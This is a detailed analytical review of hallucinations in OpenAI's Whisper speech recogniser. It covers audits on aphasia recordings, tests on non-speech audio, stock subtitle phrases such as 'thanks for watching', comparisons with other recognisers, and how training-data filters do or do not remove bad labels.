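A program then picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human reference. The researchers expected Whisper's transcripts of real speech to stay much the same and its hallucinations to differ between runs. For a speaker who said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", the April transcript added text about a mixing bowl and softened butter, while the May transcript added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments.

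Whisper hallucinated in at least one of two runs on 187 of the 13,140 segments (1.4%), and 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained a hallucination. These counts imply that 125 segments produced one in both runs and 62 in only one. Whether Whisper invents something therefore depends heavily on the recording, even though the invented words change between runs.

Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* calculates that at a hallucination rate of about 1% per sentence, an interview of 100 segments would have only a 37% chance of containing no hallucinations. The 1.7% rate that Koenecke and colleagues found for speakers with aphasia would reduce this to 18%. (Language Log gives about 15% because it uses a rate of 1.9%, apparently a misreading of the p-value of 0.019.) Both calculations treat segments as independent. A commenter on the post expects errors to cluster in recordings with a particular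 kind of noise, in which case more interviews would have no errors and the rest would have more.

The rate for the control group was 1.2%. When the researchers compared only speakers matched on traits such as age, gender, race and education, the gap widened a little, to 1.8% for speakers with aphasia and 1.1% for the control group. They suspected that pauses caused the gap, because people with aphasia pause more and Whisper might generate false text from background noise. A voice activity detector found no speech, or only very faint speech, in 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group.

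Within each group, however, segments with and without hallucinations had almost the same share of pauses.

| Group | Share without speech, hallucinated segments | Share without speech, other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers with aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control group | 16.2% | 15.4% |

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a hallucination while the others stay fixed. Pauses had a statistically significant effect, but according to the fitted coefficients, increasing pauses from 15% to 41% raises the odds by only about 28%, while adding ten words raises them by about 75%. The regression doesn't include segment length, which averaged 15.5 seconds for speakers with aphasia and 7.8 for the control group, and Whisper has more opportunities to make mistakes in a longer segment. So pauses probably contribute, but they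 explain less of the difference than the paper's abstract suggests.

The pause measure also leaves out any silence that Whisper adds. If the online service pads recordings to 30 seconds, as the published version does, it adds 20 seconds of silence to a typical ten-second segment. This padding might be why the invented text usually comes after an accurate transcript of the sentence. It can't explain the difference between the groups, because the control group's shorter segments would need more padding.

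In December 2023, the researchers submitted the 187 segments again. Only 12 still produced hallucinations, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues think an update to Whisper in late November was the likely reason. Some decline was expected because they had selected segments that had already failed, but the spring runs had averaged 156 hallucinations each among these segments, so chance can't explain most of the drop. They also resubmitted a random sample of 250 segments from the full set and found one new hallucination, which is too few to estimate a new rate.

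Speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the comparison favours the competitors because the researchers had chosen the segments on which Whisper hallucinated. A fairer test would also count the competitors' hallucinations on the other 12,953 segments.

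### Video phrases and invented violence

Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 transcripts by the harm that the invented text could do.

| Category | Share | What it covers | Example of invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence | 19% | Violence or death, sexual innuendo, stereotypes | "blood-soaked stroller" |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Made-up names, places, relationships and health conditions | "What kind of handicap did she have?" |
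| False authority | 8% | Language of YouTubers or newscasters, thanks to viewers, web links | "Thank you for watching!" |

Some transcripts belong to more than one category, and 38% belong to at least one. That is about 119 transcripts, or one in every 220 that Whisper produced. The others contain loops of the same few words or additions that the researchers considered less directly harmful. The additions counted as harmful vary widely in seriousness. One made-up relationship is "That's my daughter", which Whisper added to a story about a girl and her cat. The addition hardly matters there, though a similar one could matter in a court record.

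Only the false authority category clearly resembles video text. Koenecke and colleagues connect it to press reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, a language model. But those reports concern GPT-4's training data, so they don't show that Whisper learned from YouTube. The phrases themselves are better evidence, because a participant retelling Cinderella to an interviewer would have no reason to thank viewers.

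No known artifact explains the violent text. One participant said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife", a number of killings and a string of meaningless characters. Language Log finds this incoherence puzzling, because current language models rarely produce such garbage. Part of the reason may be temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the decoder chooses each token. The researchers left it at 0, its default, and expected nearly identical transcripts each time. But according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread on avoiding hallucinations, a setting of 0 lets the system raise the temperature automatically, depending on the probability of the text. Whisper may therefore choose tokens more randomly when the audio gives it little usable information, which would make the transcript less coherent and cause it to differ between runs.

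A subtitle credit to which the decoder assigns high probability would come out the same in April and in May, so the researchers' program, which looked for differences between the runs, would discard it. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they missed hallucinations that were identical in both runs, so their total is probably too low. They don't discuss how this affects the mix of hallucination types, but the method probably missed stock phrases more often than random text. If so, video phrases make up more than 8% of Whisper's hallucinations on these recordings. The count also leaves out text in other languages. In one December transcript of an English speaker, Whisper wrote repetitive Chinese that ended with the Chinese for "thanks for watching".

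Some hallucinations fall between these two types. The mixing bowl and softened butter sensibly continue a recipe, and an ordinary language model might well produce them after a mention of bread and butter. Cooking videos may have contributed, but no particular subtitle habit is needed to explain them. The same is true of the few words that, according to a forum user, Whisper added to a professionally recorded podcast clip. The clip breaks off abruptly, and other users suggested that Whisper was completing the sentence.

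### Hospitals and other professional users

In October 2024, the Associated Press published an investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), which *Fortune* titled *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. They interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings reported hallucinations in 8 of every 10 transcripts he inspected before he tried to improve the model. A machine learning engineer initially found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. The article doesn't explain how any of the three identified or counted hallucinations.

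These figures count whole transcripts that contain a hallucination, so they can be much higher than the 1% rate per sentence. If errors are independent, a transcript of about 160 sentences has an 80% chance of containing at least one hallucination at that rate. With segments of ten seconds, that is 27 minutes of speech, and many public meetings last longer. The Michigan researcher's estimate is therefore compatible with the AphasiaBank audit. The developer's may be too, depending on how long the 26,000 recordings were.

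The measured rates in the article come from *Careless Whisper*, which Schellmann co-wrote. Burke and Schellmann attribute the finding of 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 recordings to unnamed computer scientists. Several paragraphs later, they name Koenecke and her colleague Mona Sloane as the researchers who judged nearly 40% of hallucinations harmful or concerning. A reader could easily think these figures come from two studies that support each other.

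The article also reports that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from Nabla, which had adapted Whisper to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". The best-known example in the article is an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", but Burke and Schellmann list it among examples from the researchers' recordings, so it probably doesn't come from a patient's notes. They report no measured error rate for medical visits and no case in which a hallucination harmed a patient. The AphasiaBank rate doesn't apply directly to Nabla's tool, because Nabla had trained its version further and said it was working on the problem.

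Readers can correct invented text only if they notice it. Brown University's *Getting Better Transcriptions* warns users of the university's transcription service about repetitive or nonsensical output, which is fairly easy to spot. Plausible sentences are harder to spot, and Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology access programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf people who rely on captions can't identify them at all. Clinicians who used Nabla's tool had to edit and approve each note, but they had to work from memory because the tool deleted the recording. Nabla cited data safety as the reason, but William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". The deletion also prevents researchers from auditing those visits as Koenecke and colleagues audited the AphasiaBank interviews.

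## Tests on audio that contains no speech

To find invented text in an interview transcript, a researcher has to compare the transcript with the recording. A test on audio without speech is much easier to score. The correct transcript is empty, so any text the system produces is invented, and a program can count the failures in hundreds of thousands of clips.

Such a test also isolates the labelling process. In general, a recogniser learns a mixture over the words $w$ that the speaker may have said. When nobody speaks, $w$ can only be empty, and the mixture reduces to

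$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid w=\varnothing,\,x),$$

which is how often the labelling process attached the text $y$ to sounds like $x$. The phrases that a recogniser writes most often over noise are therefore a clue to the text that its training data had in such places. They are only a rough clue, because greedy decoding hides the less probable alternatives.

### What Whisper writes over noise

For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files. About 84% came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips, and most of the others came from three smaller sound collections. They also generated 9,301 files of white noise, pink noise and silence. They used tags to remove files that might contain speech, voices or singing, and removed all music because the tags didn't reliably separate instrumental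 pieces from songs. They seem to have kept all of UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noise in which one of the ten classes is street music, but that collection makes up only 3% of the files. They set the language to English and the temperature to 0, and left Whisper's other settings alone. They counted an output only if it contained a letter or a number.

Whisper wrote text for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. After the researchers collapsed repeated fragments, 41,231 different outputs remained. Only 1,270 of these occurred more than once, but they made up 67% of the hallucinations. The table lists some of them, and its last column gives each phrase's log-probability according to a separate English language model, which has no access to the audio.

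| Output | Share of hallucinations | Approximate number of files | Log-probability as English |
|---|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% | 30,100 | −9.22 |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% | 12,500 | −13.32 |
| so | 3.80% | 4,600 | −7.76 |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% | 3,100 | −12.42 |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54% | 660 | −28.97 |
| meow | 0.48% | 580 | −9.89 |
| subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46% | 560 | −31.13 |
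| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% | 24 | −26.73 |

Whisper wrote "meow" and the Amara credit about equally often, although the language model assigns the credit less than a billionth of the probability it assigns "meow". Recordings of cats presumably explain most of the meows. No sound resembles the Amara credit, so the training transcripts are the obvious source, as they were for the Italian QTSS credit.

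Barański and colleagues conclude that training on video transcripts is a strong factor in these results. "Thank you" is the most common output but is weak evidence for this, since people also say it at the end of phone calls and speeches. The two phrases with "watching" are better evidence because they rarely occur outside video, and together they make up 12.9% of the hallucinations. The Amara credit points to a particular group of subtitles but accounts for less than half a percent.

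The sentence "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" is almost as unlikely as the Amara credit and occurs slightly more often, but it has no obvious connection with subtitling. It may come from a repeated label in the training data, or it may be a quirk of the model. Only OpenAI can check how many noisy training clips were labelled with this sentence or the Amara credit. The shares in the table don't show this, because they count only the top-ranked text.

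### Clip length and type of sound

In a second experiment, Barański and colleagues took 200 of the files and cut or joined them to set lengths.

| Length | Files with hallucinated text | Share of that text among the 30 most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

Very short and very long clips produced the most text, and most of it consisted of stock phrases. Padding plausibly explains the result for short clips, because Whisper adds 29 seconds of silence to a one-second sound. A 30-second clip needs no padding, so its high rate must have another cause.

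The percentages may not apply to other audio. The same 200 files were not a typical sample, since their rate at their original lengths was 70.5%, compared with 40.3% for the whole collection. The 11.6% for ten-second clips is also hard to reconcile with a third experiment, which used 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips. The figures from that experiment imply an overall rate of about 41%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

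The third experiment compared types of sound. The hallucination rate varied modestly, from 31.4% for background and environmental sounds to 48.9% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Animal sounds led to more loops than other sounds, often of words such as "woof". The length experiment also suggests that the sound has a limited effect on the text, since at most 31% of the hallucinations on a cut or extended file matched the text that Whisper wrote for the original.

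Whisper's output sometimes relates to the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists a barking dog transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn transcribed as "the train is coming up". Counting these as hallucinations is correct if the process being modelled is writing down the words spoken. But a captioner who labels sounds for deaf viewers might well write something about a dog. The same list includes a jackhammer transcribed as "thank you", which a captioner would not write.

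Real recordings usually contain both speech and pauses. To imitate them, Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. These files contain real words, so the researchers could no longer treat all text as invented and counted only loops and phrases from a list of recurring hallucinations that are unlikely in ordinary English. They found hallucinations in 0.3% of the files with one second of added sound and in 44.5% of the files with 30 seconds.

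They then replaced the added sound with silence. The overall hallucination rate fell from 21.1% to 17.1%, but the share of hallucinations that included a listed phrase rose from 21.6% to 67.5%. Silence therefore produced listed phrases in about 11.5% of the files, compared with about 4.6% for other sounds. This fits the idea that many of the phrases come from subtitles placed over the quiet end of a video.

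### Why published rates differ so much

Zolkepli's benchmark, published a year after the Polish study, gives much higher rates. It has three sets of clips for which the correct transcript is empty. The first is room tone, the faint noise of a quiet room, in 42 combinations of loudness and length. The second is music, and the third is other sounds whose labels rule out a human voice. The table shows how often three OpenAI models output words.

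| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

If a lone full stop also counts, every figure in the table becomes 100%. There are only 42 clips of room tone, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the small gap between large-v3 and turbo on those clips is not meaningful.

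Counting bare punctuation as output clearly matters for room tone, where 16 of large-v3's 42 outputs contained no words. Zolkepli writes that published rates for the same model and audio differ more than tenfold depending on whether researchers count words or any output, but in his own results for OpenAI's models the largest ratio between the two counts is 1.7. Excluding music lowers large-v3's combined rate on the benchmark only from 91.6% to 88.9%. The music rate may be too high, because some of the tracks may contain singing, and transcribing sung words is not a hallucination. Neither punctuation nor music can explain the gap between 89.9% and the earlier 40.3%, because both figures exclude music and ignore bare punctuation.

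A more likely cause is Whisper's silence test, which discards a window if the no-speech probability is high and the decoder is unsure of its text. Barański and colleagues kept Whisper's default settings, which include this test. Zolkepli doesn't mention using it, and getting text from all 1,810 clips would be surprising if he had used it. He also notes that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, doesn't offer the test, so his higher rates may be closer to what vLLM users get.

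UrbanSound8K allows a better comparison, because three other groups tested large-v3 on it with different counting rules. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) counted clips that Whisper's two-part test would not discard. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded the text whenever the no-speech probability exceeded 0.6, regardless of the decoder's confidence, and counted what was left. Two of the groups and Zolkepli also used clips from FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds.

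| Audio | Source | What counts as a hallucination | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K | Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| UrbanSound8K | Aparin and colleagues | Clip passes as speech in the two-part test | about 96% |
| UrbanSound8K | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Output remains after the no-speech threshold | 76.08% |
| FSD50K, selected clips | Zolkepli | Words, apparently without a silence test | 89.9% |
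| FSD50K, selected clips | Aparin and colleagues | Clip passes as speech in the two-part test | 73.6% |
| FSD50K, selected clips | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Output remains after the no-speech threshold | 21.35% |

The last two UrbanSound8K rates differ by about 20 percentage points. Since the rules differ only in the confidence requirement, this difference estimates the share of clips on which Whisper gave silence a high probability but the two-part test kept the text because its confidence score was also high. The estimate is approximate because the two groups ran the model separately. The last FSD50K rate is also uncertain because the paper gives the same figure, 21.35%, for Whisper small, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

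Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that the medium-sized Whisper model's average hallucination rate was 13.1% with a no-speech threshold of 0.4 and 42.8% with a threshold of 0.7. When Barański and colleagues used beam search with five candidates instead of one, the hallucination rate on their mixtures of speech and separate sounds rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. The share of those hallucinations that contained a listed stock phrase roughly doubled, so stock phrases appeared in about three times as many files. A wider search more reliably finds text with a high overall probability, and over noise that text is often a subtitle phrase.

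The choice of clips can also change which phrase is most common. Wang and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the UrbanSound8K clips, or about 4,800, as "so". The larger study, which included the same collection, had slightly fewer outputs of "so" in total, at 4,600. If Whisper behaved similarly in both tests, most of those outputs came from UrbanSound8K, which made up only 3% of the files. The reason may be the length of the clips, which last at most four seconds. "Thank you" might therefore make up a very different share of the outputs in a collection with fewer ten-second YouTube clips.

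### Real recordings chosen for their failures

Zolkepli also tested 4,421 clips from real recordings in which a voice activity detector found no speech. All three OpenAI models wrote words on essentially every clip. He had chosen the clips by running large-v3 on existing recordings and keeping those where it wrote words although the detector found no speech, or where it repeated a token at least six times. A rate near 100% is therefore expected for large-v3 and doesn't measure how often that model fails on ordinary recordings.

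Selection is less of a problem for large-v2 and turbo, whose output wasn't used to choose the clips. But they are closely related to large-v3 and probably fail on much of the same audio. They are less likely to share its loops, as turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips that Zolkepli had kept because large-v3 looped.

On the clips without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known hallucinations. On clips with speech from the same source, the share was about 18% to 22%, so stock phrases are much more common when nobody speaks. The exact percentages are harder to interpret because about three quarters of the list comes from outputs that Barański and colleagues had collected with large-v3, mostly on AudioSet. Zolkepli also found most of his failures in AudioSet, so some clips may well have been in both studies. A match on those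 clips would show only that the model produced the same output twice.

### When someone really says the phrase

A model that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on all the tests described so far. Wang and colleagues nearly produced such a model in one experiment by retraining Whisper's whole decoder on noise with blank labels. The retrained model wrote text on 0.01% of the UrbanSound8K clips, but its WER on speech was 100%.

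Zolkepli's benchmark therefore includes a test on speech containing the same kind of phrase. He took phrases that had appeared at least twice in the list of known hallucinations and used text-to-speech software to say them aloud. The test set has 6,267 clips in 83 languages. When "thank you for watching" is spoken, a model that leaves it out makes a mistake. A good recogniser should transcribe these phrases when they are spoken but produce no text for noise.

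Besides OpenAI's models, Zolkepli tested two versions of Whisper that the group Mesolitica had adapted to Malay, partly by training them on audio without speech.

| Model | Words over other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| large-v3-turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 9.3% | 41.1% |

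The Malay version of turbo has an excellent result in the first column, but it recovered far fewer spoken phrases than OpenAI's turbo. It also wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips in another test, which used repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that it learned a general bias against writing text instead of learning to detect silence. He also tested short phrases in a more realistic setting by adding two seconds of room tone before and after each one. Recovery fell from 41.1% to 35.4% for the Malay model and only from 69.8% to 68.5% for large-v3.

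The repeated speech is good evidence of a bias against writing, but the recovery rates are less clear. About 92% of the synthetic speech is not in English, and both Malay versions had lost much of their ability to transcribe other languages, so they could fail on a Finnish phrase without being biased against writing. The Malay version of large-v2 still wrote words for 76.0% of the sounds, yet it recovered even fewer phrases. Zolkepli also describes the five models as lying on a line, with those that invent more text recovering more phrases. The correlation is 0.63, which could easily arise by chance among five models, especially as two of them share the same language problem.

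The test also favours large-v3, because Zolkepli used that model to check the synthetic speech and kept only the clips in which it recognised the phrase well enough. He acknowledges this advantage but argues that it can't explain a gap of around 30 points. Large-v3 still missed 30% of the phrases in the benchmark. Some of these misses may be language errors, because Zolkepli specified the language during the check, whereas in the benchmark the model had to identify it, which is difficult from two or three words.

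### Other recognisers

Few recognisers have been tested on non-speech audio as much as Whisper, but the available results vary widely. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 13.52% for NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC-Large on UrbanSound8K, using the same strict count that gave Whisper 99.97%. CTC models don't use the text already written to predict the next symbol, so one would expect a lower rate. However, the two models also had different training data, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

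NVIDIA's newer Canary-1B-v2 does have a decoder that writes text token by token. According to *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), its first stage of training included 1,200 hours of non-speech audio, about 0.2% of that stage's total. The paper tests the model's accuracy in noise by mixing music and other sounds into read speech. The model's WER rose from 2.18% with almost no noise to 19.38% when the noise was louder than the speech. Every clip in this test contains speech, so a model could do well on it and still write sentences when given silence.

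A newer model can be more likely to produce words when there is no speech. The GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* compares two Google recognisers on television news, which has many short musical interludes. The original Chirp ignored the music, while Chirp 2 frequently transcribed words that weren't there and often repeated itself. This is an observation from broadcasts, not a measured rate.

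General audio models, which answer questions about sound as well as transcribing it, can also invent speech. *MECAT* (2025) compares how several models described two segments without discernible speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", and MiMo-Audio-Instruct reported a man saying "Thank you". Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech in either segment. Two segments are too few to rank the models, and describing audio is a different task from transcribing it.

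OpenAI now recommends newer models to Whisper users, and its *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains how to switch. The company did report a test with background noise and silence for an earlier replacement, a version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe that The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* dates to 15 December 2025. OpenAI found that this version produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than its previous GPT-4o transcription models, so those models must have produced about a third as many as Whisper v2. These are the company's own figures, and they are relative, so a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 60% of clips to 6%, or from 1% to 0.1%.

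## Inspecting and filtering the training data

The phrases that a recogniser outputs when given noise are only indirect evidence about its training text. A developer who has the text can inspect it and remove what seems wrong before training. Nobody can read millions of transcripts, though, so developers write programs that search for particular warning signs.

### OpenAI's filters in 2022

When Radford and colleagues first examined the transcripts they had collected for Whisper, they found many poor ones, including many that other speech recognisers had produced. Research on machine translation had shown that training on a mix of human and machine text can seriously harm a system's performance. They therefore looked for features that people normally include in transcripts but recognisers of the time tended to leave out, such as capitals, commas, question marks and paragraphs, which are hard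 to infer from sound alone. A transcript entirely in capitals, entirely in lower case or without any commas was probably machine-generated. These rules are less useful now, because Whisper itself writes capitals and commas, so they would miss most of its output.

A second filter used one program to identify the language of the speech and another to identify the language of the transcript. The team dropped the pair if the languages differed, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept it as an example of translation into English. They also searched for nearly identical transcripts to remove duplicates and automatically generated content.

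For the last filter, the team calculated the error rate of an early version of Whisper on each source of transcripts in its training data. They then inspected sources by hand, prioritizing those that were both large and had high error rates. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with it, along with machine-generated captions that the earlier rules had missed.

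These checks are poorly suited to finding subtitle credits. The Amara line has normal capitalization, and it usually comes at the end of a transcript that a person wrote in the right language. It also adds too few words to change its source's error rate much.

OpenAI noticed invented speaker names in the model's output. Removing every transcript with speaker names from the training set would have discarded text that people had probably transcribed carefully, so the researchers left these transcripts out of only a brief final stage of training. In that stage, the labelling process never produced a speaker name, so the best possible network would give speaker names a probability of zero.

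Radford and colleagues report that this removed the behaviour, but they give no before-and-after counts. The Hacker News user who transcribed a Mandarin video still got invented names in front of the speakers' lines. The paper predates large-v3, so it can't show whether OpenAI repeated the step for later versions. The method also requires a program that can recognise the artifact in the text. A name followed by a colon at the start of a line is fairly easy to find, but subtitle credits are harder because they come in many wordings and languages.

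### Testing filters separately

Outsiders can't measure how much each of OpenAI's filters helped, because the company hasn't released the data. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built an open equivalent for English from 3 million hours of audio and 17 million transcripts collected from the public internet. Cutting the recordings into segments reduced this to 2.4 million hours, and a language check like OpenAI's left 2.01 million.

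The researchers then applied different filters to these 2.01 million hours and trained the same model on each filtered set. The model has 39 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of Whisper. The table shows the average WER after each training run on 14 collections of short recordings.

| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Share left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 100% | 37.2% |
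| Mostly upper or lower case | 1,367,506 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| Repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines, or mostly upper case | 1,139,722 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, or mostly upper or lower case | 944,106 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
| Too different from a machine transcript | 908,923 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

Every row starts from the same 2.01 million hours, so the improvements can't be summed. If they could, the case filter, the repeated-line filter and the machine comparison would together bring the WER down to 1.4%. The filters must catch many of the same transcripts.

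The repeated-line filter looks for lines that exactly match the line before, which Ngo and colleagues associate with machine-generated transcripts. They say such repeats can misalign the text with the audio. The repeats could also do simpler damage by teaching the model to write every line twice. This would insert as many words as the speaker said, giving a WER of 100% on that recording. If the unfiltered model did this on one recording in seven, that alone would raise WER by about 14 points, roughly the size of the improvement. The paper doesn't break down the errors by type, so this is only a guess.

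OpenAI's case rule was less useful. On its own it lowered the WER by 4.8 points. But once the researchers had removed transcripts with repeated lines or mostly capitals, removing the mostly lower-case ones as well took out another 196,000 hours and raised the WER from 21.9% to 22.6%. They therefore kept lower-case transcripts in their final training set. The paper gives only one result per filter, so the 0.7-point difference may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

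The final set has about 1 million hours. The smallest model trained on it has an average WER of 20.5%, compared with 20.1% for the equivalent English version of Whisper. The 20.5% is only 0.2 points lower than the WER of the model in the last row of the table, so the text rules seem to add little to the machine comparison.

Ngo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data, using a model with 74 million parameters. When they cut the final set to a twentieth of its size, about 50,000 hours, and kept the total amount of training the same, the average WER on short recordings rose by only 2.1 points. For small models like these, bad transcripts did much more harm than having fewer good ones.

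The paper also describes its search for near-duplicates in enough detail to work out what would happen to a subtitle credit. The program breaks each transcript into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The Jaccard similarity $s$ of two transcripts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. To avoid comparing every pair directly, the program computes 112 hash values for each transcript, in 14 groups of eight. For two transcripts, each hash value agrees with probability $s$. The program marks the pair as duplicates if all eight values in any group agree, which happens with probability

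$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

This probability is 77% for a similarity of 0.75 and only 5% for a similarity of 0.5. If two transcripts of 1,000 words each share only the Amara credit, and every word is one token, they have one sequence in common out of 1,991. Their similarity is then about 0.0005, and the probability is practically zero. A million videos could therefore end with the same credit without any two counting as duplicates. The search removed 505,000 transcripts, or 3%.

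Ngo and colleagues published the identifiers of the recordings and transcripts in both the raw collection and the final set. Anyone can search those transcripts for credits, which is impossible with Whisper's data. The paper doesn't report how many credits there are.

### The machine comparison on one subtitle segment

For the most effective filter, Ngo and colleagues calculated the WER between each recording's uploaded transcript and a machine transcript of the same audio. They removed whole documents with a WER above 50% and individual segments with a WER above 70%. The document rule mainly catches transcripts that are unrelated to the recording. Removing individual segments preserves the good parts of a transcript that is badly aligned elsewhere.

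Suppose a presenter says "That's all for today" and the last seconds of the segment contain only music. The subtitle text is "That's all for today. Subtitles by the Amara.org community", and the machine correctly writes "That's all for today". The texts differ by five words, but the WER depends on which text is the reference, and the paper doesn't specify this. If the machine's text is the reference, the WER is 5/4, or 125%, and the filter removes the segment. If the subtitle text is the reference, the WER is 5/9, or 56%, and the segment stays in the training set with the unspoken credit in its transcript.

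| Words spoken | Machine transcript | WER, machine text as reference | WER, subtitle text as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | 125% | 56% |
| 20 | Correct | 25% | 20% |
| 0 | Empty | undefined | 100% |
| 0 | The same Amara credit | 0% | 0% |

If a segment has $n$ spoken words and the machine transcript is accurate, a five-word credit in the caption gives a WER of $5/n$ with the machine transcript as the reference, or $5/(n+5)$ with the caption as the reference. The filter therefore removes the credit only from segments with at most seven spoken words in the first case, or at most two in the second. Removing the credit also discards the correctly transcribed speech in that segment. A captioner who shortens "I, uh, I want it" to "I want it" stays under the segment limit whichever text is the reference, so the filter mostly doesn't remove differences in transcription conventions.

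The last row of the table is the most worrying. If the recogniser has itself learned to write the Amara credit over music, its text matches the subtitles perfectly, and the filter treats the bad label as ideal. The same recogniser would also make a correct label look bad if it wrote "thank you" where the subtitle file is rightly blank. A developer who removes that segment as a mismatch loses a correct example of silence. Losing correct examples while keeping bad ones caused the fault in the example with 1,000 silent segments. A developer can reduce this risk by using a recogniser that seldom writes text over music, or a separate program that detects speech.

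### How strict a filter should be

A stricter limit removes more bad labels but also removes correct ones. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, looked for the best balance on 90,000 hours of Japanese speech from the internet, divided into 72 million samples. They trained a CTC model on all the data for about three passes, then used it to transcribe the same samples and calculated the CER between each transcript and the original label.

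A quarter of the samples had a CER of 2.9% or less, so their labels were probably almost correct. More than 3 million, or about 4%, had a CER of 100% or more. Matsuura and Mimura conclude that these labels didn't reflect the speech at all. They then trained the model further on only the samples below a CER limit, and repeated this with limits from 0% to 90%.

Two of their samples, translated into English, show the effect of the limit. One label reads "but where the knee bends", but the recording starts in the middle of "where". The model's output was "are the knee bends", and the resulting CER of 25.0% correctly exposed the extra text in the label. The other label, "using lightly grilled sardine", is correct, but the model transcribed "sardine" as "starting", for a CER of 11.5%. A limit of 10% removes both samples, a limit of 30% keeps both, and a limit between the two CERs, such as 20%,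 removes only the sample with the bad label.

The best limit was between 20% and 40% on all three test collections. The CER fell by up to 6.4% in relative terms, for example from 100 character errors to about 94. Limits of 10% or less improved the model little, although they presumably left the cleanest labels. Matsuura and Mimura think such strict limits remove too much variety, because a sample that is hard to recognise gets a high CER even if its label is correct.

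Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They took the model they had trained with a limit of 30% and trained it further on 500,000 samples, chosen at random from those below various limits. They tested it on distant-microphone recordings of people talking in cafés, in museums and beside roads.

| Further training | CER on noisy speech |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Labels that matched exactly (0%) | 38.4% |
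| Limit of 10% | 37.3% |
| Limit of 20% | 36.8% |
| Limit of 30% | 36.7% |

Training on labels that exactly matched the model's own transcripts made the model worse at transcribing noisy speech. The amount of data can't explain this, because every training set had the same number of samples. Speech that the model transcribes perfectly is likely to be clear, and more training on clear speech doesn't help much with background noise.

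The method assumes that the model hasn't memorised the bad labels it is meant to detect. Matsuura and Mimura consider memorisation unlikely with 72 million samples, and they found the method especially useful for text that misplaced time stamps had added or cut off. The assumption is reasonable for isolated mistakes like these, but less so for a credit that recurs in thousands of recordings, because the model can learn to write it over closing music. The CER would then be zero, and even the strictest limit would keep the label. A CTC model can't use the words it has already written to continue a credit, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

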